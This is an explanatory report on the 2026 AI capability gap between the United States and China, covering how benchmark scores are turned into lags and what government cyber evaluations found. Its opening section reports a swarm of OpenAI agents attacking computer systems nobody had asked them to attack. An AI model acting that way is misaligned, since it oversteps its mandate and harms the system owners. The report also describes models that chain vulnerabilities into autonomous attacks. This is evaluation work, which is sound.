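# Capability gaps between national AI programmes: their size, their durability and their use in safety agreements

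## What is a capability gap between countries, and why does safety policy depend on it?

A capability gap between countries is the measured difference between their best artificial intelligence (AI) models. Analysts state it as a score gap or a lag. A score gap is the difference in points or per cent on a test. A lag is how many months earlier the leading country reached the follower's current level. Almost all of the argument concerns the United States and China, whose models are ahead of everyone else's, according to The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* (July 2026).

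Safety policy came to depend on the capability gap when AI developers began to call for slower progress. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the leading American developer Anthropic, called on companies to slow the rate at which their models improve so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of agents from his competitor OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A day later President Trump played the idea down, telling reporters in Ireland that America leads China and "I want to keep it that way" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Both men assume an American lead, but they disagree about whether it allows a slowdown.

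### Models, benchmarks and compute

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts step by step during training while feeding the model data. Using the finished model to turn a user's input into an output is called inference. Both stages require compute, or processing power, which in practice means time on advanced chips. Developers commonly measure training compute in floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Every answer requires inference compute, so the amount available limits how many copies of the model can work at once. It also affects the quality of the answers to some degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, describes "inference-time scaling", in which a developer gives a finished model more compute per problem and the model solves harder ones.

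A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as programming problems whose solutions must pass automatic checks. Researchers test models from both countries on the same benchmark and compare the scores. However, developers can prepare a model for a well-known test. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared this to college entrance exams, where a high mark may reflect either ability or practice at that kind of exam.

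The frontier is the group of most capable models in existence at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what models can do, sets no minimum parameter count or amount of training compute, and lets the boundary shift as the technology improves. That boundary moves quickly. In July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, third in the world. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

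Outsiders can usually test only the public frontier, meaning the models that developers have released. Some of these are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Others are closed models, which stay on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can log, limit or cut off their use. Most Chinese developers have released their best models openly, while the leading American ones keep theirs closed. Open release makes it harder to say that a model belongs to a country, because once a Chinese company has published a model's parameters, a hospital in Brazil or a competitor in California can run the same model. The Economist recommends that other countries keep open-weight models in reserve in case Washington or Beijing cuts them off from the frontier.

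### What a national AI programme consists of

Private companies build nearly all the models that appear in international comparisons, so a "national AI programme" is mostly a collection of separate companies rather than one project with one director. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese ones into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok) and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the funding is also private, at least in America, where OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, by The Economist's count. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what those two do, according to 80,000 Hours.

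Such a collection of companies is national mostly because of the law they work under, as two disputes involving Anthropic showed in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over whether the armed forces could use its model Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products. In June the Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two strongest models. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, as Hendrix recounted in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026). Within four months, the same government had treated Anthropic both as a supplier its agencies must drop and as an asset to keep from foreigners.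 Any prediction of what "the American programme" will do has to account for disputes like these.

The Chinese state already reviews companies' AI systems before release to control their content. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* describes a move towards requiring that the most capable Chinese models be closed and available only to approved users. The state also helps fund the industry. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts state spending on AI and semiconductors at tens of billions of dollars, some of it through a national investment fund for chips. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most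 kinds of intellectual work).

Chips are the part of a national AI programme least tied to one country. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, and Chinese companies rent many of these chips in data centres abroad. ByteDance, for example, runs a cluster of them in Norway. It therefore makes sense to count compute under the country whose laboratories use it, wherever the data centre is.

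Outsiders cannot test military and intelligence uses of AI, and published gaps compare commercial products. Anthropic writes that the People's Liberation Army already buys commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for tighter limits on chip sales to China, but Brookings also describes a long-standing effort by China's military and security agencies to use AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* acknowledges the importance of military uses but leaves them out of its analysis. No public benchmark could rule out that either government is hiding a much better general model, though this seems unlikely, because commercial frontier models are expensive and states have a record in this sort of research that The Economist calls "feeble".

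### Level, copies, adoption and inputs

People who call a country "ahead in AI" may be referring to how capable its best model is, how many copies it can run, how widely its economy uses AI, or its AI papers, patents, talent and funding. A country can lead on one of these and trail on another.

The capability of the best model determines which tasks AI can do at all, including dangerous ones. Anthropic's paper gives the example of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. The paper argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model this capable before an American one did, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

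The number of copies of a model that a country can run depends on its chips, because once the model is trained, each further copy needs only inference compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that America has about nine times as much compute as China. On this estimate, if the two countries had equally good models, America could still run about nine times as many AI workers, whether in offices, in the armed forces or in defending computer networks. More AI workers can also lead to better models, because they can do AI research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but that at equal model quality its research is only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot split every problem into pieces that run side by side.

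Adoption depends less on having the best model. A factory that inspects parts by camera, for example, has little use for one. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power comes from deploying AI at scale and that China may already be years ahead there. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* puts the use of AI in Chinese manufacturing at 67 per cent, nearly double the American share. Anthropic considers model capability more important than adoption but concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by deploying them faster. These are serious claims about economic and military strength, but they can't be used to estimate how soon China will have a model that can do what Mythos Preview does.

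Inputs cause the most confusion because they look like early signs of capability. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) lists China's lead in research citations, patents and robotics alongside the shrinking difference between models, as though they were parts of one trend. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that several such inputs are weaker evidence than they look. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for missing chips. Returning scientists make headlines, but 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025.

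Composite indices combine all of this into a single number. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) scores the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4 on a scale with seven weighted dimensions, of which technical performance counts for 15 per cent. The United States leads by 2.9 points on that dimension, and China leads by the same amount on "social impact", for which the paper cites mobile payments, smart cities and industrial robots. These two leads cancel out, and most of the overall American lead of 8.7 points comes from policy and the size of the industry. The overall score is therefore no use for estimating how much time a country would lose by slowing down.

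Officials also sometimes describe the gap without saying what they are comparing. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was three to six months behind the US, not years. The White House later clarified that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

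Strictly, the term "capability gap" refers only to the difference in how capable countries' best models are. The number of model copies a country can run is also relevant wherever chips are, because the same chips train and run models. Adoption and the other inputs are part of a wider economic competition, so a safety argument that relies on them must also explain how they relate to what the models can do.

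### Two opposite uses of the same lead

Some people in the safety debate argue that America is far enough ahead of China to slow down and test its models properly without falling behind. Others argue that China is so close that any slowdown, and perhaps any strict regulation, would put it in first place. Both arguments assume that if a country slows down by more than its lead, a competitor that has not slowed will overtake it. Amodei's essay takes the first view but recognises this limit. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that a slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes".

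People on both sides of the debate over slowing US AI development have cited a Chinese lag of about six months. In June 2026 Sacks, who had by then left office, argued against a licensing agency for AI by saying, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In December ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* started from a lag of six to seven months and concluded that America could slow down and probably keep its lead, without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

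Supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree that if the leader is six months ahead and gives up four months of progress while the follower keeps its old speed, two months of lead remain. Sacks sees this as losing two-thirds of the advantage. ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that the follower would keep its speed, because Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from American models and would have less to learn from if those models came out more slowly. The two sides also disagree about how much lead must be left at the end, and about whether an unsafe American model is worse than a Chinese model that arrives first. A more exact figure for the lag would not settle any of these disagreements. Parrack hardly relies on the lag and bases the case for slowing down on America's lead in compute, which shifts the argument from how capable the models are to how many copies can be run.

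A larger estimate of the lead does not seem to make people more willing to slow down either. Also in September 2026, Trump put the American lead at "maybe a year, even a year and a half" and still rejected a halt, according to Fakti.bg's *US and China enter new phase of AI battle*. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. Judging by the policies on offer, Qian concludes that their answer in practice is "the larger, the better". If that is right, the time-in-hand argument has a flaw, because its supporters can always ask for a bigger lead before slowing down.

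Euronews suggests that a follower that has nearly caught up has little reason to agree to slow down. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports Chinese commentators' view that the American camps for and against a slowdown both want to contain China's AI and preserve American dominance.

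## How is a gap turned into a number?

The six-month lag that both camps quote depends on which tests analysts pick, how they place the models on one scale and how they convert a distance on that scale into months. In the spring of 2026, careful sources that made these choices differently put the gap between America and China at 2.7 per cent, 460 points and eight months.

### Ratings from users' votes

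The 2.7 per cent comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which concluded that the gap in model performance had "effectively closed". The figure is based on ratings from the Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, which is 2.7 per cent of 1,464.

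The ratings work like chess ratings. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that started the site, explains that they predict how often one model will beat another. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Chess federations update ratings after games because players improve and decline, and the group at first did the same after every vote. A released AI model mostly stays the same, so in late 2023 the group switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which keeps this relation between ratings and win rates but fits the ratings to all the votes at once.

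For a difference of 39 points the formula gives 0.556, which means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100, leaving ties aside. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points, which corresponds to being preferred 73 times in 100. So it's fair to call the 2026 gap small, at least as far as voters can tell.

A percentage is a poor way to express the gap, because the formula for predicted win rates uses only the difference between two ratings. If the Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the predicted win rates would stay the same, but the gap would become 39 divided by 464, or 8.4 per cent. If it added 1,000 points, the gap would be 1.6 per cent. The level of the ratings is a convention. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published rating code, the top model is rated only 1,124, and a 39-point lead at that level would be 3.6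 per cent. The choice of divisor is not settled either. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3 per cent in one place and 3.4 per cent in another, evidently because one figure divides by the leader's rating and the other by the follower's.

The win rate has a real but narrow meaning. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that it describes only success against other contestants. If someone's chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50 to 73 and then to 88 per cent, they have not gained two equal units of mathematical ability. The Arena also tests models only on what its visitors ask. When both models can answer easily, the votes reveal little about which could do harder work.

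### One scale for many tests

Benchmarks with right and wrong answers avoid the dependence on taste, but a plain average of their scores depends on how many easy and hard tests go into it. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version. When CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it assumed that the probability of a model solving a task is

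p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so a more able model's odds are higher than a less able model's by the same factor on every task. CAISI collects the results of many models on many tasks and searches for the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because it lets tasks differ only in difficulty.

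CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to the benchmarks within each domain. V4 came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 46 per cent to GPT-5.5's 79 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the only listed test of abstract reasoning. Counting every listed benchmark equally would have given mathematics three times the weight of abstract reasoning and made V4 look closer to GPT-5.5. The overall scale in CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), draws all fifteen of its benchmarks from the other four domains, so it measures something slightly different from the May scale.

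CAISI reports ability in points, with 400 points standing for a tenfold change in odds, as on the Arena. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The gap of 460 points corresponds to a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90 per cent of the time. Its odds are 9 to 1. Dividing by 14 gives V4 odds of about 0.64 to 1, which is a success rate of 39 per cent. The same gap looks quite different on easier and harder tasks:

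| GPT-5.5 succeeds | V4 would succeed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88% | 11 |
| 90% | 39% | 51 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 |
| 10% | 1% | 9 |

A test that is very easy or very hard for both models will make them look similar. Each model's score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap lies between roughly 420 and 500 points, and the factor between 11 and 18.

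A fourteenfold difference in odds is nevertheless much larger than the benchmark scores suggest at first sight. On CAISI's hacking challenges GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent and V4 32 per cent, a fivefold difference in odds and the largest on any benchmark where neither model had a perfect score. Averaging over easy and hard tasks probably accounts for much of the discrepancy. Suppose that GPT-5.5 would solve half of a benchmark's tasks 99 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time, and that V4's odds on every task were one-fourteenth of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 would then average about 75 per cent and V4 about 47 per cent, and the odds on those averages differ only by a factor of 3.3. The one-parameter model may also fit badly, since it assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

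### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, drops that last assumption in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that Epoch estimates for each benchmark. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly equal capability well, as long as their capability is close to its difficulty. WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a wider range.

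CAISI runs its evaluations itself, using the same agent software and the same limits on how much text a model may process for every model. Epoch combines its own test runs with independent leaderboards and developers' reports, so most models have scores on only some of the tests. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common, but Epoch can still compare them through models from the years between, which have scores on both older and newer tests. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the extremes provide little information. It leaves out vote-based ratings, which have no fixed minimum or maximum.

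The formula determines only relative positions, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. As with the Arena, this makes percentages useless. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" but gives a rough conversion. When the index began, a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, which the non-profit evaluator METR measures by how long the tasks take humans.

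Epoch AI also refits the whole scale whenever new results arrive, which moves the scores of models that have not changed. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 in the data Epoch used in May 2026 and 161.71 in the data it used in September. Anyone who combines a gap from one date with a trend from another has to check whether the scale shifted between them.

Some critics doubt that capability can be measured on a single scale. The Effective Altruism Forum essay compares the ECI to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100, and argues that the spacing between ECI scores comes from the statistical model. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, and estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. The measured gap between countries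 can also depend on which ability is tested. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about equal overall to an American model from December 2025, a gap of six months, but about equal in cyber security to one from February 2026, a gap of four months.

### How Epoch measures a lag

Measuring the gap in time avoids the problem of uneven spacing on the scoring scale. To find when American models were last at the Chinese level, an analyst only needs to know how the models rank, and stretching part of the scale would not change the ranking. The gap may still depend on which ability is tested, because the ranking may differ from one ability to another.

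Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day since 2023. It takes the score of the best Chinese model available on that day, finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, and counts the time in between. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. It also discards the first model in the data from each country, because these were probably not the best models of their time. The lag averaged seven months up to the end of 2025.

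Under this rule, the count starts when an American model first scored higher than the Chinese model. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and has a score of 151.00 in Epoch's September data. The best American score was 150.29 until 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.06, so Epoch's rule puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind on the day of its release. Counting from the release of GPT-5 Pro, the American frontier model with the closest score, gives about six and a half months. Counting from the end of August 2025, when Epoch's fitted trend line for the frontier passed 151, gives about seven and a half. All three are reasonable estimates of how far behind Kimi K2.6 was.

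When the frontier has been flat, the look-back rule can also turn a small difference in score into a large difference in lag. On the September scores, DeepSeek-V2, released on 7 May 2024, was 1.6 points below GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the rule put it almost 14 months behind. If it had scored one point higher, it would have counted as equal to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The only American model ahead of it by then would have been a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, and the lag would have been four weeks. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for DeepSeek-V2 is eight points wide. A lag for a single date can therefore be close to worthless, though averaging over many days smooths out such jumps.

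### Looking back and looking forward

The look-back rule measures how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. But a government considering a pause needs to know when the follower will match the leader's current best model.

GPT-4 illustrates the difference. On the scores in Epoch's comparison of the two countries, the first Chinese model to surpass it appeared in May 2024, 14 months after its release. A look-back figure from March 2023 could not have shown this, because the count from GPT-4 had only just begun. The look-back lag then grew by one day every day and peaked just before a Chinese developer caught up, too late to help predict how long GPT-4's lead would last. GPT-4 was also unusual because, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it topped the index for about a year, while the next-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over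 three months. American competitors struggled to beat GPT-4 too, so the 14 months reflect an exceptional model as well as Chinese slowness.

A forward-looking lag becomes known only once the follower has caught up. On the September scores, GLM-5.1 surpassed GPT-5 after eight months. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, still had no Chinese equal at the beginning of September, so its lag is at least six months and could be much longer. An average of only the models that China has already matched tends to be too short, because it leaves out leads that have not ended yet.

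The backward lag is roughly the score gap divided by the leader's past speed, and the forward lag is roughly the score gap divided by the follower's future speed. The two lags are equal if both countries improve at the same steady speed, and otherwise they differ. If the gap is eight points and the leader has been gaining 14 points a year, the backward lag is about seven months. If the follower gains 20 points a year from now on, it will reach the leader's present level in about five months, and if it gains ten, it will need almost ten months. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories would slow down if American models came out more slowly. This is a claim about the follower's future speed, so the backward lag cannot confirm or refute it.

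### Why eight points can mean four months or eight

Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models shows how much the conversion from points to months can matter. It resembles the national comparison, since most leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading American models are closed. Epoch found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average eight points behind the best closed ones, with a 90 per cent interval of seven to eleven. If the doubling rule from the index's early days still holds, a model eight points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long. Over the same period, the open-weight models lagged by an average of four months.

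Epoch AI separately estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that rate, eight points is about seven months, not four. But this calculation mixes two versions of the scale, because the eight points come from the May scores and the trend comes from the September scores. On the September scores, the January-to-May gap is about nine points, or nearly eight months at 14 points a year. On the May scores, a straight line from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 rises by about 12 points a year, which makes eight points equal to eight months. With consistent data, the contrast is therefore between four months and about eight.

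About two months of the difference come from a generous definition of catching up. For this comparison, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time, rather than using the one-point tolerance. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits, which can happen even when its best estimate is clearly lower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

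The remaining two months or so come from using a straight trend line instead of the leader's actual history. As with Kimi K2.6, the look-back rule counts from the later American release that passed the follower's score, while a trend line usually crosses that score earlier. The frontier was also rising faster than its long-run trend, so each point of the gap represented less time than the trend implies. On the September scores, it gained 11.7 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or more than 16 points a year.

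The same division converts Stanford's 39-point Arena gap into time. The top American rating rose 98 points in 13 months, from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026. At that rate, 39 points is about five months. This is a crude estimate from two dates, and it assumes that Arena ratings kept the same meaning throughout. Stanford described the gap as effectively closed, but the estimate falls within the range of lags that Epoch had measured since 2023.

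## How far apart are the United States and China?

In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs, that Chinese language models were years behind American ones and that America could regulate AI without losing its lead. OpenAI had released GPT-4 three months earlier, and its lead over Chinese models on Epoch AI's index turned out to be 14 months. Most estimates of the gap since then range from four to ten months, depending on the date and the kind of task.

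### General capability up to the end of 2025

The longest series of estimates is Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, which starts in 2023. Every model that led Epoch's index from then to December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The gap shrank and then widened again in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 139.4 points in April, and a reasoning version of it scored 145.3 in late July. That was two points below Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released earlier that month. Then Chinese scores stopped rising. Between September and December, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released four more models that scored between 144.6 and 145.3. The top American score rose to 150 with GPT-5 in August and to 154 with Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the gap was almost nine points by December.

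The lag also grew. In July, the best Chinese score fell between those of two American models from the spring, the March version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which put China three to four months behind. In December, it still fell between them, so the lag had grown to about eight months. A figure quoted in December would therefore have been about twice one quoted in July, although the best Chinese models had hardly changed.

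These scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for the July version of Qwen3 runs from 141.9 to 148.4, which includes o3's score of 146.8. A Chinese model may therefore have matched o3 within months of its release, but the benchmark data are not precise enough to show whether one did.

Chinese scores rose again in 2026, and in April Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 brought the lag back down to about five months.

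### Tests by the US government

CAISI's tests are a useful check on these estimates. In its first large evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security.

Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model yet. CAISI did not state a lag, but its scores allow a rough estimate. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, Kimi K2 Thinking got 93 per cent right and GPT-5, which was three months older, got 92. Kimi K2 Thinking did much worse on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it solved 40 per cent, against 74 per cent for GPT-5 and 47 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months older than Kimi K2 Thinking. It also fell ten points short of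 Opus 4 on a benchmark of real programming problems. The lag was therefore longer than five months in hacking and programming, and perhaps only three in mathematics.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated an overall lag of about eight months, because it found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months, since they put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI is a US government body with an interest in the answer, but it took precautions that make its figure more credible. It chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The questions in two of its nine benchmarks are not public, so developers cannot easily train on them. In one of these, PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another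 programming language and CAISI counts how many hidden tests the new version passes. V4 scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

CAISI also found an American lead of roughly eight months over a longer period, when it used 16 benchmarks to fit trend lines to the two countries' frontier models in a set of 35. Epoch AI found an average lead of seven months, using a different set of tests and a different rule for counting time.

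By July CAISI's estimate had fallen to six months, because GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (or Zhipu), was about level overall with GPT-5.2. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both much newer than GPT-5.2. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent.

The fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six may overstate China's progress that spring. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within three percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that CAISI listed for both, and GLM-5.2 was clearly better only at hacking challenges. The gap probably shrank partly because CAISI's overall scale no longer included abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly.

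### The summer of 2026

American opinion moved further than CAISI's estimates did. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley were praising GLM-5.2, which seemed to match Opus 4.8 as an agent. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called it "as good as the currently available models" from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The currently available models did not include Anthropic's two strongest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had switched off under the US export order described earlier.

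Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2 fourth in the world in June, and that the nearest Western equivalent was about four months old. The article considered the true lead larger, because Chinese models tended to do worse on tests with secret questions. It also reported that Chinese developers had been pessimistic earlier in the year about outclassing American models before 2030. After GLM-5.2's release, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it would not take that long.

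Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It ranked third on a league table, which made the American lead seem to be over, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth. July was an unusually favourable time for China to be compared with the United States, because Kimi K3 was brand new and several American models that would soon overtake it had not yet come out. The fall of six places doesn't mean that the lag tripled, since a model's rank depends on how many competitors release something new.

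Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3. KrASIA reported that it came second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects, and that GLM-5.2 came fifth. Fable 5's average rank across the projects was 2.9, and GLM-5.3's was 4.5. KrASIA took this as a sign that Z.ai was becoming more competitive in software engineering and agent work but had not overtaken the American models in general. American developers released newer models in the autumn, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the beginning of December, ChinaTalk still started its analysis from a lag of six to seven months, almost exactly the average for 2023 to 2025.

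### Open-weight models as stand-ins for Chinese ones

Several of the best recent studies compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 the two comparisons are nearly the same, because the leading open-weight models in these studies are Chinese.

Open-weight models were a looser guide to Chinese capability in 2025, partly because some good ones were American. The open-weight model with the best Cybench score that autumn was gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August. In CAISI's tests it solved half of the benchmark's hacking challenges, while Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 each solved 40 per cent.

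Some strong Chinese models are closed. Alibaba did not release the parameters of Qwen3-Max. In the Arena ratings for March 2026, the best open-weight model was ten points below the best Chinese model, so the best Chinese model must have been closed. Using the lag of open-weight models to estimate China's lag would therefore have slightly overstated it. If Beijing begins to keep its most capable models closed, the overstatement could become much larger.

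The averages have also differed. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months, or about seven index points, when its average for China was seven months. Different periods and counting rules may account for part of this difference, but it is large, and people often use the two numbers interchangeably. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI's open-weight average was four months. Its *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a much narrower test from September 2026, which asks models to reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score on that test had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

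### The lag in hacking ability

The lag matters most directly for safety in cyber security. While only closed models have a given hacking ability, defenders can use them to find and repair weaknesses. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, attackers can use it without restrictions, and nobody can recall the model after people have downloaded it. The lag is an estimate of how much time defenders have before then.

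The most detailed public estimate is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. In one of two tests, the institute gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does, and allowed five attempts at each. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

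The institute also had the models attack simulated computer networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months combines these two results. The four comes from the short tasks and the seven from the long attacks, so the range is not a margin of error around a single measurement. V4 did worse than the range implies, because on the network it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model that stalls halfway through an attack may also lack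 planning ability rather than hacking skill.

The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It did not publish those earlier tests or name the models, some of which may have been American, so this is weaker evidence about China than about open-weight models. A separate study by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, gives a similar figure for early 2026. It measured ability on 291 tasks by how long the tasks take people, and found that open models trailed by 5.7 months. The length of task that AI could handle had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. On that trend, the best open model could manage attacks that take people about half as long as those the best closed model could manage.

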